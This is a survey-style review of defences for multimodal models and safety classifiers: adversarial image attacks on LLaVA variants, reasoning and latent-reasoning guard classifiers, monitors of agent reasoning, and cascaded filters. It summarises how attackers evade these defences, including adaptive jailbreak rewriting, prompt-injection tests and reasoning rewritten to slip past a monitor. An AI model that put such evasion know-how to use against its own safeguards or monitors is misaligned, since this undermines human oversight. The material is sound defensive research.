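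A rule such as "ignore the manipulation" has the same limitation, so McDonald and colleagues propose that inference-time compute helps more when the model's training data better reflects the components of the attacked input. They call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). Under this hypothesis, the model need not have seen that rule applied to an attacked picture, because it may have learned about altered pictures and about following instructions separately and can then combine the two.

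The hypothesis predicts that extra computation will help robust models more than ordinary ones, widening the gap between them. McDonald and colleagues use the amount of adversarial training and the size of the perturbation budget as stand-ins for how well the training data reflects an attack.

### Three versions of LLaVA

Most of the experiments compare three versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model. The scores below are averages over two captioning tests and two question-answering tests, under a white-box attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

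- **LLaVA-v1.5** had no adversarial training and scores 1.0.
- **FARE** has the same design, but its developers briefly retrained the CLIP encoder on attacked ImageNet pictures with a budget of 2/255. It scores 20.1.
- **Delta2** had adversarial training throughout, with a budget of 8/255, and scores 61.5.

FARE trains the encoder to give an attacked picture nearly the same embedding as the original CLIP gave the clean one. *Robust CLIP* (2024) reports an average error on this task under attack of 903.8 for ordinary CLIP and 103.9 for this version of FARE.

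Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) introduced Delta2 in *Double Visual Defense*. They trained a CLIP encoder from scratch on captioned web pictures, altering each picture to make the encoder match it with the wrong caption. They then trained the full model to answer questions about pictures altered to make it predict the wrong next word. Two members of the team also worked on the RICH study.

### Making a round ball look like a cube

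In the main white-box test, the model had to name the shape, colour or texture of an object in one word. For a picture of a soccer ball, for example, the attacker wanted the answer "cube". The defensive instruction was to defer to the accompanying text if it conflicted with the picture. For the soccer ball, the text was "A round soccer ball sits in the grass". The researchers repeated the text up to five times as a simple way to add computation.

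The attacker took up to 100 gradient steps and included the instruction in the gradient calculation, so the attack was adapted to the defence. The table shows the number of steps before the model gave the attacker's answer, averaged over four pictures with three questions each.

| Model | Budget | No instruction | Text once | Text three times | Text five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
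| FARE | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| FARE | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| Delta2 | 16/255 | no success | no success | no success | no success |

At an attack budget of 64/255, which lets every pixel value change by up to a quarter of its full range, only Delta2 gained much from the instruction. At 16/255, closer to the changes FARE had seen in training, FARE gained too. In a second version of the test, which called the ball an "object" in the question, repeating the text five times delayed the attack on FARE by about 1 step at 64/255, 14 at 16/255 and 23 at 8/255. This trend is good evidence for the hypothesis, because the model stays the same and only the distance from its training data changes.

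Most of Delta2's gain came from the first copy of the text, which added 25 steps. The next four copies together added 12. Each average had a standard error of 8 to 10 steps. Repetition looked more useful in the second version of the test, where the average rose from 39.7 steps with one copy to 61.1 with five.

At the larger budget, the attack on Delta2 visibly reshaped the ball into something like a cube, and the shape was more convincing when the prompt included the instruction. Perturbations made using robustified networks also mislead people, so "cube" may have been a fair description of some of the final images.

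### The text gave away the answer

The repeated sentence contained the correct answer as well as a warning about manipulation, so a model could follow the instruction without understanding the picture. A defender who had a reliable description of every picture would not need the model to look at the pictures.

The result may therefore reflect competition between two sources of evidence. Suppose each attack step adds an amount r to the picture's pull towards "cube", and the attack succeeds when the total exceeds m, or m + b when the prompt includes the text. The number of steps is then

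n = (m + b) / r

Adversarial training lowers r. With m = 6 and b = 1.2, the text delays the attack from 6 steps to 7.2 if r = 1, and from 24 steps to 28.8 if r = 0.25. The same text therefore adds four times as many steps for the robust model, even though that model follows instructions no better. So a steeper rise in steps is not enough to establish the hypothesis.

Delta2 gained more than this calculation predicts. Five copies of the text multiplied its steps by 2.5, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary model. This could be because Delta2 uses the instruction better, or because the picture's influence levels off as the attack on a robust model uses up its budget, which would let the text outweigh the picture for longer.

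Models may also rely more on text simply because there is more of it. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) cites earlier findings that long written reasoning can make vision-language models pay less attention to the picture. McDonald and colleagues tested whether length alone had an effect by replacing the sentence with random tokens. On one picture with a budget of 64/255, the attack on Delta2 took 15.5 steps with no added tokens and between 18 and 37.5 with them. The increase was smaller and less regular than with meaningful text, and the test used only two runs.

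The number of steps also doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. An attack that takes 63 steps instead of 25 requires two and a half times as much computation, but the model still gives the wrong answer. A published average near 100 suggests that the researchers counted failed attacks as 100 steps, so the averages combine slower successful attacks with failed ones.

Delta2 withstood every attack at 16/255 in the main test without the instruction, but this result may depend on the attack's settings. The step size was 0.1, which is about 25/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a single step was larger than the whole budget. Finer steps or more attempts might have succeeded.

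### A warning without the answer

Another experiment used a defensive prompt that warned the model without giving it the answer. The picture showed baseball players, with an insult and a refusal to answer printed across it. The attacker altered the picture within a budget of 16/255 to make the model repeat the printed words. The prompt told the model that text in the picture would not influence its answer and that it should describe only the other parts.

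McDonald and colleagues measured the attacker's loss, −log P(target words), which is higher when the attack is further from success. After 300 steps, the warning raised the loss for Delta2 from 12.4 to 21.1, making the target words at least 6,000 times less likely. FARE's loss hardly changed, from 7.0 to 7.2. The attack succeeded on the ordinary model with the warning but not without it.

This matches the predicted order, but the benefit appeared only when the researchers began the model's answer with a correct description of the picture. Without that description, the warning had little effect on any of the three models. With random tokens in its place, Delta2's loss rose only from 11.3 to 12.3.

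McDonald and colleagues suggest that the prepared description let the model satisfy both the request and the warning by stopping. This explanation is plausible, and the failure with random tokens supports it. But nobody using a real model supplies the correct answer in advance. The warning also reduced the probability of an output that was already unlikely, since a loss of 12.4 means a probability of at most about 4 in a million. With two runs per condition, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a warning would stop an attack that otherwise works.

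### Written reasoning on transferred images

The researchers also tested written reasoning, using the 200 altered photographs from Attack-Bard and their clean originals. Each model chose from 30 labels, either immediately or after describing the picture in up to 500 tokens. The attack was the same for every model and was not adapted to any model's defences.

| Model | Clean, direct answer | Clean, with reasoning | Altered, direct answer | Altered, with reasoning | p-value, altered |
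|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% | 0.042 |
| FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% | 0.0046 |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% | 0.0045 |

McDonald and colleagues required a p-value below 0.01, so they count the improvement on altered photographs as significant for the two robustified models but not for the ordinary one. This difference in significance doesn't establish that reasoning helped the robustified models more. With reasoning, the ordinary model got 13 more pictures right and Delta2 got 22 more. Judging from the p-values, each gain has a standard error of six to eight pictures, so the gap of nine could easily be chance.

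Reasoning removed 41% of the ordinary model's errors on clean photographs but only 10% on altered ones. For Delta2, the adversarially trained model, it removed 28% and 29%. The attack seems to have taken away much of the usual benefit of reasoning, and adversarial training restored it.

But Delta2's accuracy without reasoning was 62.0% on both sets, so these perturbations had no measurable effect on it. Reasoning helped it recognise difficult photographs, altered or not. This supports the view that adversarial training protects the ordinary benefits of reasoning, but it can't show that reasoning repaired damage from an attack, because the attack did no measurable damage.

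Much larger models did not do better. When the models chose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, reasoning raised Llama-3.2-Vision-90B's accuracy on the altered photographs from 27.0% to 27.5%, and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B's from 13.0% to 18.0% (p = 0.013). On clean photographs, their accuracy rose by 5 and 10.5 points, respectively. Neither model had been adversarially trained, and size alone evidently did not make up for that.

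### Robustifying a model that already reasons

InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which makes it the closest match to o1 in the study. McDonald and colleagues retrained its vision encoder with the FARE method, then tested the model at fixed reasoning lengths ranging from one token to thousands. On the altered photographs, longer reasoning helped substantially with the retrained encoder but little with the original.

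In one example, the models were shown a photograph of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. In 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the robustified model mentioned the snout 28 times and identified the insect correctly. The original model mentioned it four times, concluded that there was no snout, and got the answer wrong. In both models, the extra reasoning built on the encoder's output.

This is the best evidence for the hypothesis in a true reasoning model, because the two versions differ only in whether the encoder was retrained. The researchers averaged 30 runs to reduce noise, and the retraining needed only one machine with four GPUs. However, the version they feature was an early checkpoint from one of several training runs, and some of the other versions gained little from longer reasoning.

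Versions trained with smaller budgets, such as 4/255, are exceptions to the idea that robust models gain most from reasoning. They began with higher accuracy on the altered photographs but improved less with more reasoning, and they did worse on clean photographs. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already provided most of the gain that reasoning could have. If so, adversarial training and reasoning sometimes provide the same benefit, and a model can be too robust to benefit much from more reasoning. The hypothesis as stated gives no way to predict when this will happen.

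None of these experiments combined written reasoning, a robustified encoder and a white-box attack. The white-box tests used repeated text or a warning, and the tests of written reasoning used transferred images. The published results don't show how well the robustified InternVL would resist an adaptive attacker who optimised an image to mislead it after it had finished reasoning.

### Evidence from other groups

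In *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) had already reported that written reasoning made ordinary models more robust to altered pictures, "but not substantially".

*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had no adversarial training against white-box perturbations of 4/255. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which writes out its reasoning, fell from 72.7% to 10.9% on one set of visual questions. Three models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words fell from about 70% to between 1.8% and 3.8%. Replacing those vectors with zeros barely changed accuracy, so the hidden reasoning had little influence on the answers and could hardly have defended them.

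Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) partially replicate the RICH result in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They added warnings about possible manipulation to the prompts of LLaVA models under a strong attack with a budget of 8/255. The changes barely helped the ordinary model but further improved robustified ones. But some of the prompts contained random strings or sentences instead of a warning, so the gains don't necessarily come from following a rule. They also note that an attacker who knew the modified prompt might get around it.

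In the same study, however, adding random noise to each picture before passing it to the model helped the ordinary model most, raising its scores under attack from near zero to about the level of robustified models. In that model, noise moved the encoder's output for an attacked picture back towards its output for the clean one, increasing their similarity from 0.53 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. For a robustified model, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, so there was little to correct.

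The noise still helped against an attacker who averaged over many noisy copies, but Malik and colleagues say the benefit does not extend to a fully adaptive white-box attack. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) reports a more elaborate defence that changes each incoming picture to counteract a possible attack. It needs no retraining and beat the best earlier method of this kind by up to 30.6 points. The paper's tests included attacks adapted to the defence, but similar defences have often failed once outsiders attacked them.

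These methods work on the image before the model interprets it, so they don't depend on the model understanding the attack. If their gains hold up, the RICH applies to defences that rely on reasoning or instructions, not to every use of inference-time compute.

Adding a second encoder also uses more computation, but it can make a model less robust. Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA both a robust encoder and ordinary CLIP. The attacker only had to fool the weaker encoder, so at a perturbation size of 8/255, the average score on two captioning tests and one question-answering test was 8.0, compared with 43.5 for the robust encoder alone.

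### What adversarial training costs

Wang, Xie and colleagues say that Delta2's training causes little or no loss of performance on clean pictures. Malik and colleagues found a modest drop with a similar approach. Replacing CLIP with a robust encoder of the same size lowered the average captioning score on clean pictures from 100.3 to 96.1, and adversarially training the rest of the model lowered it to 92.1. Accuracy on questions fell from 54.5% to 51.9% and then 49.4%. Accuracy under the strongest attack rose from zero to 25.9% and then 30.2%.

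The order of training matters too. When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to a LLaVA model that still had its ordinary encoder, the clean captioning score fell to 54.8 and the model still had no robustness to the strongest attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues had also tried this, and their model stopped working. Training a robust encoder from scratch often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary CLIP training.

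McDonald and colleagues recommend combining adversarial training with inference-time defences, but mainly for models with security uses. Their own figures help explain the restriction. With reasoning, the ordinary LLaVA model is right on 82.0% of clean photographs and 44.5% of altered ones, and Delta2 on 72.5% and 73.0%. If a share a of all pictures has been altered, the two models are equally accurate when

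82.0 − 37.5a = 72.5 + 0.5a

which gives a = 0.25. Delta2 makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers have altered more than a quarter of the pictures, although a stronger attack would lower that threshold. A general assistant will rarely face so many attacks. For a safety filter, overall accuracy is the wrong measure, because one harmful request that gets through may matter more than many mistakes on harmless ones.

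## Safety classifiers that reason before they decide

Some safety filters now reason about a message before deciding whether to let it through. With the same base model, reasoning usually adds a point or two of accuracy on fixed test sets, and a classifier that decides in one pass can do about as well as one that writes out its reasoning. It is much less clear whether reasoning helps against an attacker who adapts to the filter, because developers mostly tested these classifiers on prompts collected in advance.

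### From labelled examples to a written policy

A conventional safety classifier learns from thousands of messages that people have labeled safe or unsafe under some policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), such a classifier never receives the policy itself and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common. In use, it processes each message once and outputs a label. If the policy changes, the developer has to retrain it.

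gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models from OpenAI, takes the policy and the message together. It writes out how the policy applies to the message and then gives a verdict, so a developer can change the rules by editing text. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, for example, without labelling any posts first.

GuardReasoner learned to reason from another model's explanations. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, describe three stages:

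1. They gave GPT-4o about 127,000 labelled examples, including the correct labels, and asked it to write the steps that lead to those labels.
2. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write such steps and then the labels.
3. They had the models answer the same examples several times, and trained them further on the ones they got right only some of the time.

The finished classifier predicts whether a request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. It generates about 260 tokens per item, compared with 17 for a version trained only on labels.

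Most of these studies measure accuracy with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A filter that catches 90 of 100 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones has an F1 score of 180/210, or 85.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. The formula gives misses and false alarms equal weight, so filters with similar scores can make very different errors. Two versions of ARBITER, a classifier described below, score 81.9 and 80.1 on the same test set. The first misses 8% of harmful prompts and flags 38% of harmless ones, while the second misses 26% and flags 13%.

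### The same base model with and without reasoning

Liu and colleagues report a very large benefit from reasoning, but they compared it with a weak baseline. When trained on the same four data sets, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 67.5 with labels alone and 83.3 with reasoning, before the third stage. The label-only model scored 78.9 when trained on just one of those data sets, so the extra data had made it worse, mainly at spotting refusals. At judging whether a response was harmful, the label-only model trained on all four sets scored 79.8 and the reasoning model scored 80.0.

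They also tested general-purpose models with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The instruction raised GPT-4o's average from 73.7 to 78.6 but GPT-4's only from 79.6 to 79.9. These models declined to answer at least a quarter of the requests, and the team counted each non-answer as a "harmful" or "refusal" verdict. Some of GPT-4o's gain may therefore reflect a change in how often it declined.

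Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) make the cleanest comparison in *Safety Through Reasoning*. They trained one 8-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways on the same safety data. One version was trained both with and without written reasoning, so that a user could switch the reasoning off. They also tested each version on custom policies, some of which contradict the rules in the training data, for instance by allowing slurs in a game.

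| Training | Reasoning written in use | F1, seven safety benchmarks | F1, custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | None | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Full reasoning | About 300 tokens | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| One-sentence reasoning | About 15 tokens | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Both modes | None | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| Both modes | Full | 84.6 | 86.8 |

Training with reasoning slightly improved the classifier's results on the safety benchmarks, but having it reason before each decision didn't improve them further. The version trained both with and without reasoning did just as well with its reasoning switched off, and one sentence of reasoning worked as well as fifteen. If deliberation corrected many mistakes, longer reasoning should have helped.

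Custom policies are a partial exception. Full reasoning scored 3.3 points higher than labels alone, and nearly all of the gain came from the test set whose rules can contradict the training data. A classifier can apply a policy it learned in training without intermediate steps, but it has to read an unfamiliar policy and work out how it applies, and the steps seem to help somewhat with that. This resembles the o1 results, where more reasoning helped most when the prompt contained a clear rule.

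OpenAI's figures don't isolate the effect of reasoning. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model labelled a message correctly under every one of several policies 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the gpt-oss model it was built from. Both models reason, so the difference comes from the additional training. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard reasoning from the policy.

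### A case for each side

A model that writes a single line of reasoning may settle on an answer early and then only generate support for it. GuardReasoner's training could encourage this, since GPT-4o was given the correct label before it wrote each explanation. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, released in July 2026, which is designed to prevent this. ARBITER first writes the best case that a prompt is safe and then the best case that it is unsafe, using up to 24 tokens for each. It compares the two in up to 40 more tokens, picks the stronger one, and outputs a label with the words that made the prompt unsafe.

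The researchers trained separate versions of ARBITER on three data sets and tested each version on all three. ARBITER averaged 79.9 over the nine combinations, and a version of the same Llama model without reasoning averaged 78.3. ARBITER scored higher in eight of the nine.

Some or all of this gain may come from a change in the training method. Ordinary training averages the error over every token, so a one-word label counts for little next to about 90 tokens of argument. ARBITER's training averages the error within each part of the output and gives the label ten times the weight of the reasoning. With ordinary training, arguing both sides did worse than no reasoning in eight of the nine combinations, and a simpler style of reasoning did worse in all nine. Islam and colleagues did not try the new weighting on the model without reasoning, which might also have benefited because it had to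 output formatting and quoted phrases along with its label.

ARBITER's final label doesn't always follow from the comparison it writes first. Two people read 200 of its outputs and judged that the comparison favoured the correct side about 80% of the time and agreed with the label about 85% of the time. The same version's error rates on the full test set imply that its labels are right about 86% of the time on an even mix of safe and unsafe prompts. The label therefore seems somewhat more accurate than the comparison, which is hard to explain if the model bases the label only on the comparison.

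### Reasoning in hidden states

If the words aren't essential, a classifier might keep the computation and leave out the text. Three classifiers from 2026 attempt this.

CoLaGuard, which Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, introduced, starts as a model that writes its reasoning. Training then replaces the written steps one at a time with hidden ones. At each hidden step, the model feeds this mixture back into itself as the next input:

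next input = 0.6 × h + 0.4 × e

Here h is the internal state the model has just computed, and e is a weighted average of the vectors for its most likely next words. In the larger model, a small trained layer then adjusts the result. After six steps, the model outputs its labels.

RealGuard (Liu, Li and colleagues, *REALGUARD*, 2026) also feeds its state back, but the number of updates varies. After each update, it calculates the probability that reasoning is over, and it stops when this passes 0.7 or after six updates. The team also trained a separate small model to write an explanation afterwards, on request.

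*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-Guard, which adds 32 trained placeholder tokens after the prompt: 8 for the safe case, 8 for the unsafe case and 16 for the comparison. The model processes the prompt and all the placeholders in one pass, without looping. Training pushes the internal states at the placeholder positions towards the states ARBITER has while writing the matching text. The placeholders allow more parallel computation but, unlike a loop, don't make the computation deeper.

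| Classifier | Computation before the label | Step by step or one pass? |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | About 260 written tokens | Step by step |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Written reasoning, at low, medium or high effort | Step by step |
| ARBITER | Up to 88 written tokens | Step by step |
| CoLaGuard | 6 hidden updates | Step by step |
| RealGuard | 1.6 to 3.3 hidden updates on average, depending on model size | Step by step |
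| LR-Guard | 32 placeholders | One pass |

On ordinary test sets, all three match classifiers that write out their reasoning. CoLaGuard scored 83.78 against GuardReasoner's 83.77. RealGuard beat GuardReasoner by 1.0 to 1.8 points, depending on model size. LR-Guard beat its teacher, ARBITER, in six of nine combinations, but its average lead across all nine was 0.2 points, so the two are practically equal.

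LR-Guard's result counts against the need for deliberation in use, since a single pass performed no worse on these tests. Deliberation may still matter in training, because LR-Guard learned from a model that writes out its arguments. Matching ARBITER was also not a very demanding test, since ARBITER gained little over a model without reasoning. Islam and colleagues did not report results for a version without the placeholders, so the placeholders may contribute little. They did show that the placeholders carry relevant information, because swapping in the states from a prompt with the opposite label generally made the model less confident of the right answer.

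Sai and colleagues also found some evidence in favour of looping. When they reduced the number of hidden steps in the trained CoLaGuard, its score fell from 83.8 with six steps to 82.4 with four, 82.3 with two and 80.9 with none. They conclude that every step contributes, but they had trained this model with six steps, and a model trained with none might have scored higher than 80.9. Six steps of plain feedback, without the predicted words mixed in, reached only 81.8.

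RealGuard has the better control. Liu and colleagues started from the same GuardReasoner models and used matched settings to train one version to reason in hidden states, one to output labels directly, and one to keep writing its reasoning.

| Model size | Labels directly | Written reasoning | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 81.5 | 82.0 | 82.7 |
| 3 billion | 83.0 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
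| 8 billion | 83.0 | 83.6 | 85.0 |

Classifiers that used hidden loops scored 1.2 to 2.1 points higher than those that labeled inputs directly, well beyond the variation of 0.1 to 0.2 points between RealGuard's training runs. Classifiers that wrote out their reasoning did about as well as those that labeled directly. Iteration therefore seems to provide a small benefit on these test sets, even without written reasoning.

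### What a decision costs

On one high-end GPU processing prompts in batches of 50, ARBITER takes 0.664 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.067 seconds for a baseline without reasoning. A service that receives 1,500 prompts a second would need about 1,000 such GPUs instead of 100. When it processes prompts one at a time, ARBITER takes 9.8 seconds per prompt, which is far too slow for a chat service that waits for the verdict before replying.

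Batching and software affect processing times so much that only comparisons within a study are meaningful. GuardReasoner's largest model takes 36 milliseconds per item in its developers' test, 792 in the RealGuard study and 4,408 in the CoLaGuard study. In the developers' test, writing out the reasoning made the model 2.6 times slower than the label-only version. Islam and colleagues cite a similar result from Sreedhar and colleagues, whose model took 171% longer with full reasoning but only 35% longer with one sentence of reasoning.

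Hidden reasoning avoids most of this slowdown. RealGuard is 12.6 to 15.7 times as fast as GuardReasoner, and CoLaGuard is 12.9 times as fast. LR-Guard is 10.9 times as fast as ARBITER in batches of 50 and 19.4 times as fast on single prompts. LR-Guard is still 3.5 to 4.6 times as fast as ARBITER when it reconstructs the written arguments on request, so skipping the text explains only part of its advantage. ARBITER's tenfold slowdown is therefore probably larger than 88 tokens of reasoning require.

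Developers sometimes use written reasoning despite the computation it requires. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has taken up as much as 16% of total computation in some of its recent launches. It limits this computation by using faster classifiers to select what to examine.

### Test sets made of old attacks

Liu and colleagues say that GuardReasoner is more robust to adversarial attacks, citing a lead of 5.4 points on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot queries that includes some attacks. The runner-up was GPT-4o instructed to reason, so the lead doesn't measure the effect of reasoning. On WildGuardTest, their other set of requests that includes attacks, GuardReasoner scored 89.2 and WildGuard, a classifier of similar size that doesn't write out its reasoning, scored 88.9.

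Sreedhar and colleagues also report that reasoning helps especially on adversarial benchmarks. Their two examples are XSTest and OpenAI's moderation set, but Liu and colleagues list both as containing no adversarial prompts. XSTest includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. These requests are a useful test, but nobody wrote them to get past a filter.

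The RealGuard study includes a test on 3,095 adversarial examples, of which 2,210 come from a collection called WildJailbreak.

| Classifier | Mean F1, ordinary benchmarks | F1, adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, 1 billion | 81.7 | 92.0 |
| RealGuard, 1 billion | 82.9 | 89.2 |
| GuardReasoner, 3 billion | 82.5 | 94.0 |
| RealGuard, 3 billion | 84.3 | 94.1 |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | 84.0 | 93.6 |
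| RealGuard, 8 billion | 84.9 | 92.6 |
| CoLaGuard, 8 billion | – | 88.2 |

Hidden reasoning scores higher than written reasoning at every model size on the ordinary benchmarks, but lower at two of the three sizes on the adversarial examples. CoLaGuard equals GuardReasoner on ordinary prompts but scores more than five points lower on adversarial ones. These results could mean that writing the steps out helps a classifier work out what someone is really asking for in a disguised request.

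However, the ranking on WildJailbreak may mostly reflect how readily each classifier labels prompts harmful. ARBITER's published error rates imply that harmful prompts outnumber harmless ones there by more than nine to one, so a filter that flagged every prompt would score about 95. RealGuard's largest model scored 95.7 and GuardReasoner's scored 96.6.

ARBITER and LR-Guard are easier to judge because their developers report both kinds of error. On WildJailbreak, ARBITER misses 3.9% of the harmful prompts and flags 7.6% of the harmless ones. LR-Guard, which makes a single pass, misses 3.3% and flags 9.1%. At least on this collection, a classifier doesn't need to write out its reasoning or loop to catch known attacks. Neither study tested a version without any reasoning on WildJailbreak, so the results don't show how much the reasoning contributed.

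### Attackers who respond to the classifier

A low miss rate on old attacks gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each new prompt had an independent 3.9% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker would have about an even chance of success after 18 attempts. Real misses probably cluster on certain requests, which would make blind repetition less effective, but an attacker can also learn from each refusal and adjust the next prompt.

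None of the results so far involve an adaptive attacker. Sai and colleagues leave adaptive attackers for later work. *RSafe* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a classifier to reason, and says that deliberate reasoning "is also expected" to make such a classifier more robust under adversarial conditions. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but a gain on a fixed test set doesn't confirm it.

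OpenAI tested whether known jailbreaks could make gpt-oss-safeguard produce harmful content, but only when it was used as a chatbot. In another chatbot test, which may matter more for classification, user messages tried to make the models say "access granted" against their instructions. The larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the models they were built from. OpenAI considers this less important because it recommends the models only for internal use. But even a classifier used internally reads text from outsiders, and if it follows instructions in that text, it can reach the wrong verdict. Testing the models as classifiers would show whether the weakness carries over.

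Other studies of guards did let the attacker adapt:

- *SelfGrader* (2026) tested several filters against programs that rewrite a prompt in response to the filter's feedback. One such program got 93% of its prompts past Prompt Guard, a small classifier. In another test, the attacker searched for extra text that would make each filter answer "allow". This gained little against Llama Guard, a single-pass filter, but 47% of the prompts got past it anyway.
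- *AttriGuard* (2026) presents a defence that checks what caused each of an agent's actions. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 61 tasks. The attacks still had a low success rate, and a further test on one model allowed 500 attempts.
- *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reran its attack program against the finished guard, called SkillSonar. The guard lowered attack success from 43.3% to 8.3% for attacks on private data, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for the hardest of six kinds of attack.

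These results show that some protection can survive adaptation, though the amount can vary greatly between kinds of attack. Because they compare one defence with another, or a guard with no guard, they can't show whether reasoning was responsible. The missing experiment would have the same attacker adapt separately to each mode of a classifier that can run with its reasoning on or off, such as the one from Sreedhar and colleagues.

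RealGuard's stopping rule should also be tested this way. Its largest model makes only 1.6 hidden updates on average, and an attacker might find prompts that make it stop even sooner, much as human testers found a prompt that made the o1 models reason less.

### Monitors that read an agent's reasoning

A monitor has a harder reading task than a filter because the evidence may be spread over a long record of an agent's reasoning and actions. More reasoning effort might therefore help a monitor more than it helps a filter. The closest published measurements mostly vary something other than reasoning effort.

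*ReasoningShield* (2025) compares how well two families of classifiers find harmful content in models' written reasoning. GuardReasoner, which was trained on ordinary requests and responses, averaged 78.7 with 1 billion parameters and 80.6 with 8 billion. ReasoningShield was trained on reasoning texts and averaged 87.5 with 1 billion. Training on reasoning texts therefore raised the 1-billion-parameter average by almost nine points, while making GuardReasoner eight times larger raised its average by about two. The comparison holds the style of training roughly constant but does not vary how long the classifiers reason.

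*TraceGuard* (2026) tests a monitor against an adaptive attacker. The monitor looks for corrupted reasoning steps that lead a model to a wrong answer. An attack program could use the monitor's verdicts to rewrite each reasoning text over 20 queries, as long as it kept the wrong answer and the number of steps. The monitor's advantage persisted, though one version let through more of the rewritten texts than another. The task itself may make evasion difficult, because superficial rewording can leave a contradiction between steps, and repairing it can remove the attack. A monitor that compares all the steps can detect the contradictions that remain, which is a more specific advantage than thinking for longer.

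The closest evidence on reasoning effort comes from filters, and it is mixed. Sreedhar and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning from one sentence to about fifteen and saw no significant benefit on standard safety tests, while CoLaGuard gained about three points when it went from zero to six hidden steps. gpt-oss-safeguard has three effort levels, but OpenAI doesn't report classification accuracy separately for each. Its results by effort level are for general-knowledge questions in 14 languages, where the larger model's accuracy rose from 78.1% at low effort to 80.9% at high effort. Those results are little evidence of whether the same model, given more time, would notice one harmful action in an agent's long record.

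## Fast safety filters backed by slower checks

Reasoning about every message costs too much for many services, so developers often use a cascade, in which a cheap filter screens every message and passes only suspicious ones to a slower check. This resembles a person glancing at a scene and then deliberating, except that the person can look at the whole scene again, while the slower check never receives messages the filter doesn't flag.

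### What a cascade costs and catches

If the filter costs c₁ per item, the slow check costs c₂, and the filter escalates a share e of all items, the average cost is

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

If a filter uses 1 unit of compute per item and a slow check uses 10, running the slow check on only 10% of items brings the average to 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 units, compared with 10 for running it on everything. In *StepShield* (2026), simple rules that used almost no compute settled 74.2% of an AI agent's steps, so monitoring took about a quarter of the compute needed to send every step to a language model.

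The share of attacks caught is

caught = d₁ × d₂

where d₁ is the share of attacked items that the filter flags and d₂ is the share of those that the slow check then catches. With 70% and 95%, the system catches 66.5%. A perfect slow check would raise this only to 70%, but a filter that flagged 90% would raise it to 85.5%.

False-alarm rates multiply in the same way. If the filter flags 10% of harmless items and the slow check upholds 2% of those flags, the system wrongly refuses only 0.2% of harmless items. A developer can therefore set the filter to flag more items, which raises d₁ but sends more items to the slow check.

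### Anthropic's classifiers, before and after staging

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), ran one classifier on the user's prompt and another on the model's answer as it appeared. Either could block, and there was no escalation to a slower check. Both were trained on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

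They then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. The goal was to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a field. None of the 113 reports submitted described a strategy that got answers to all ten test questions, even at half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

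That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. A later version, with different rules, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated attacks, but the red-teamers (people hired to attack the system) had not tested that version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first-generation system found one universal jailbreak.

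Separate classifiers also had a structural weakness, because an answer can look harmless when read without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with a single "exchange" classifier that reads both. This took 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to avoid running it on every exchange.

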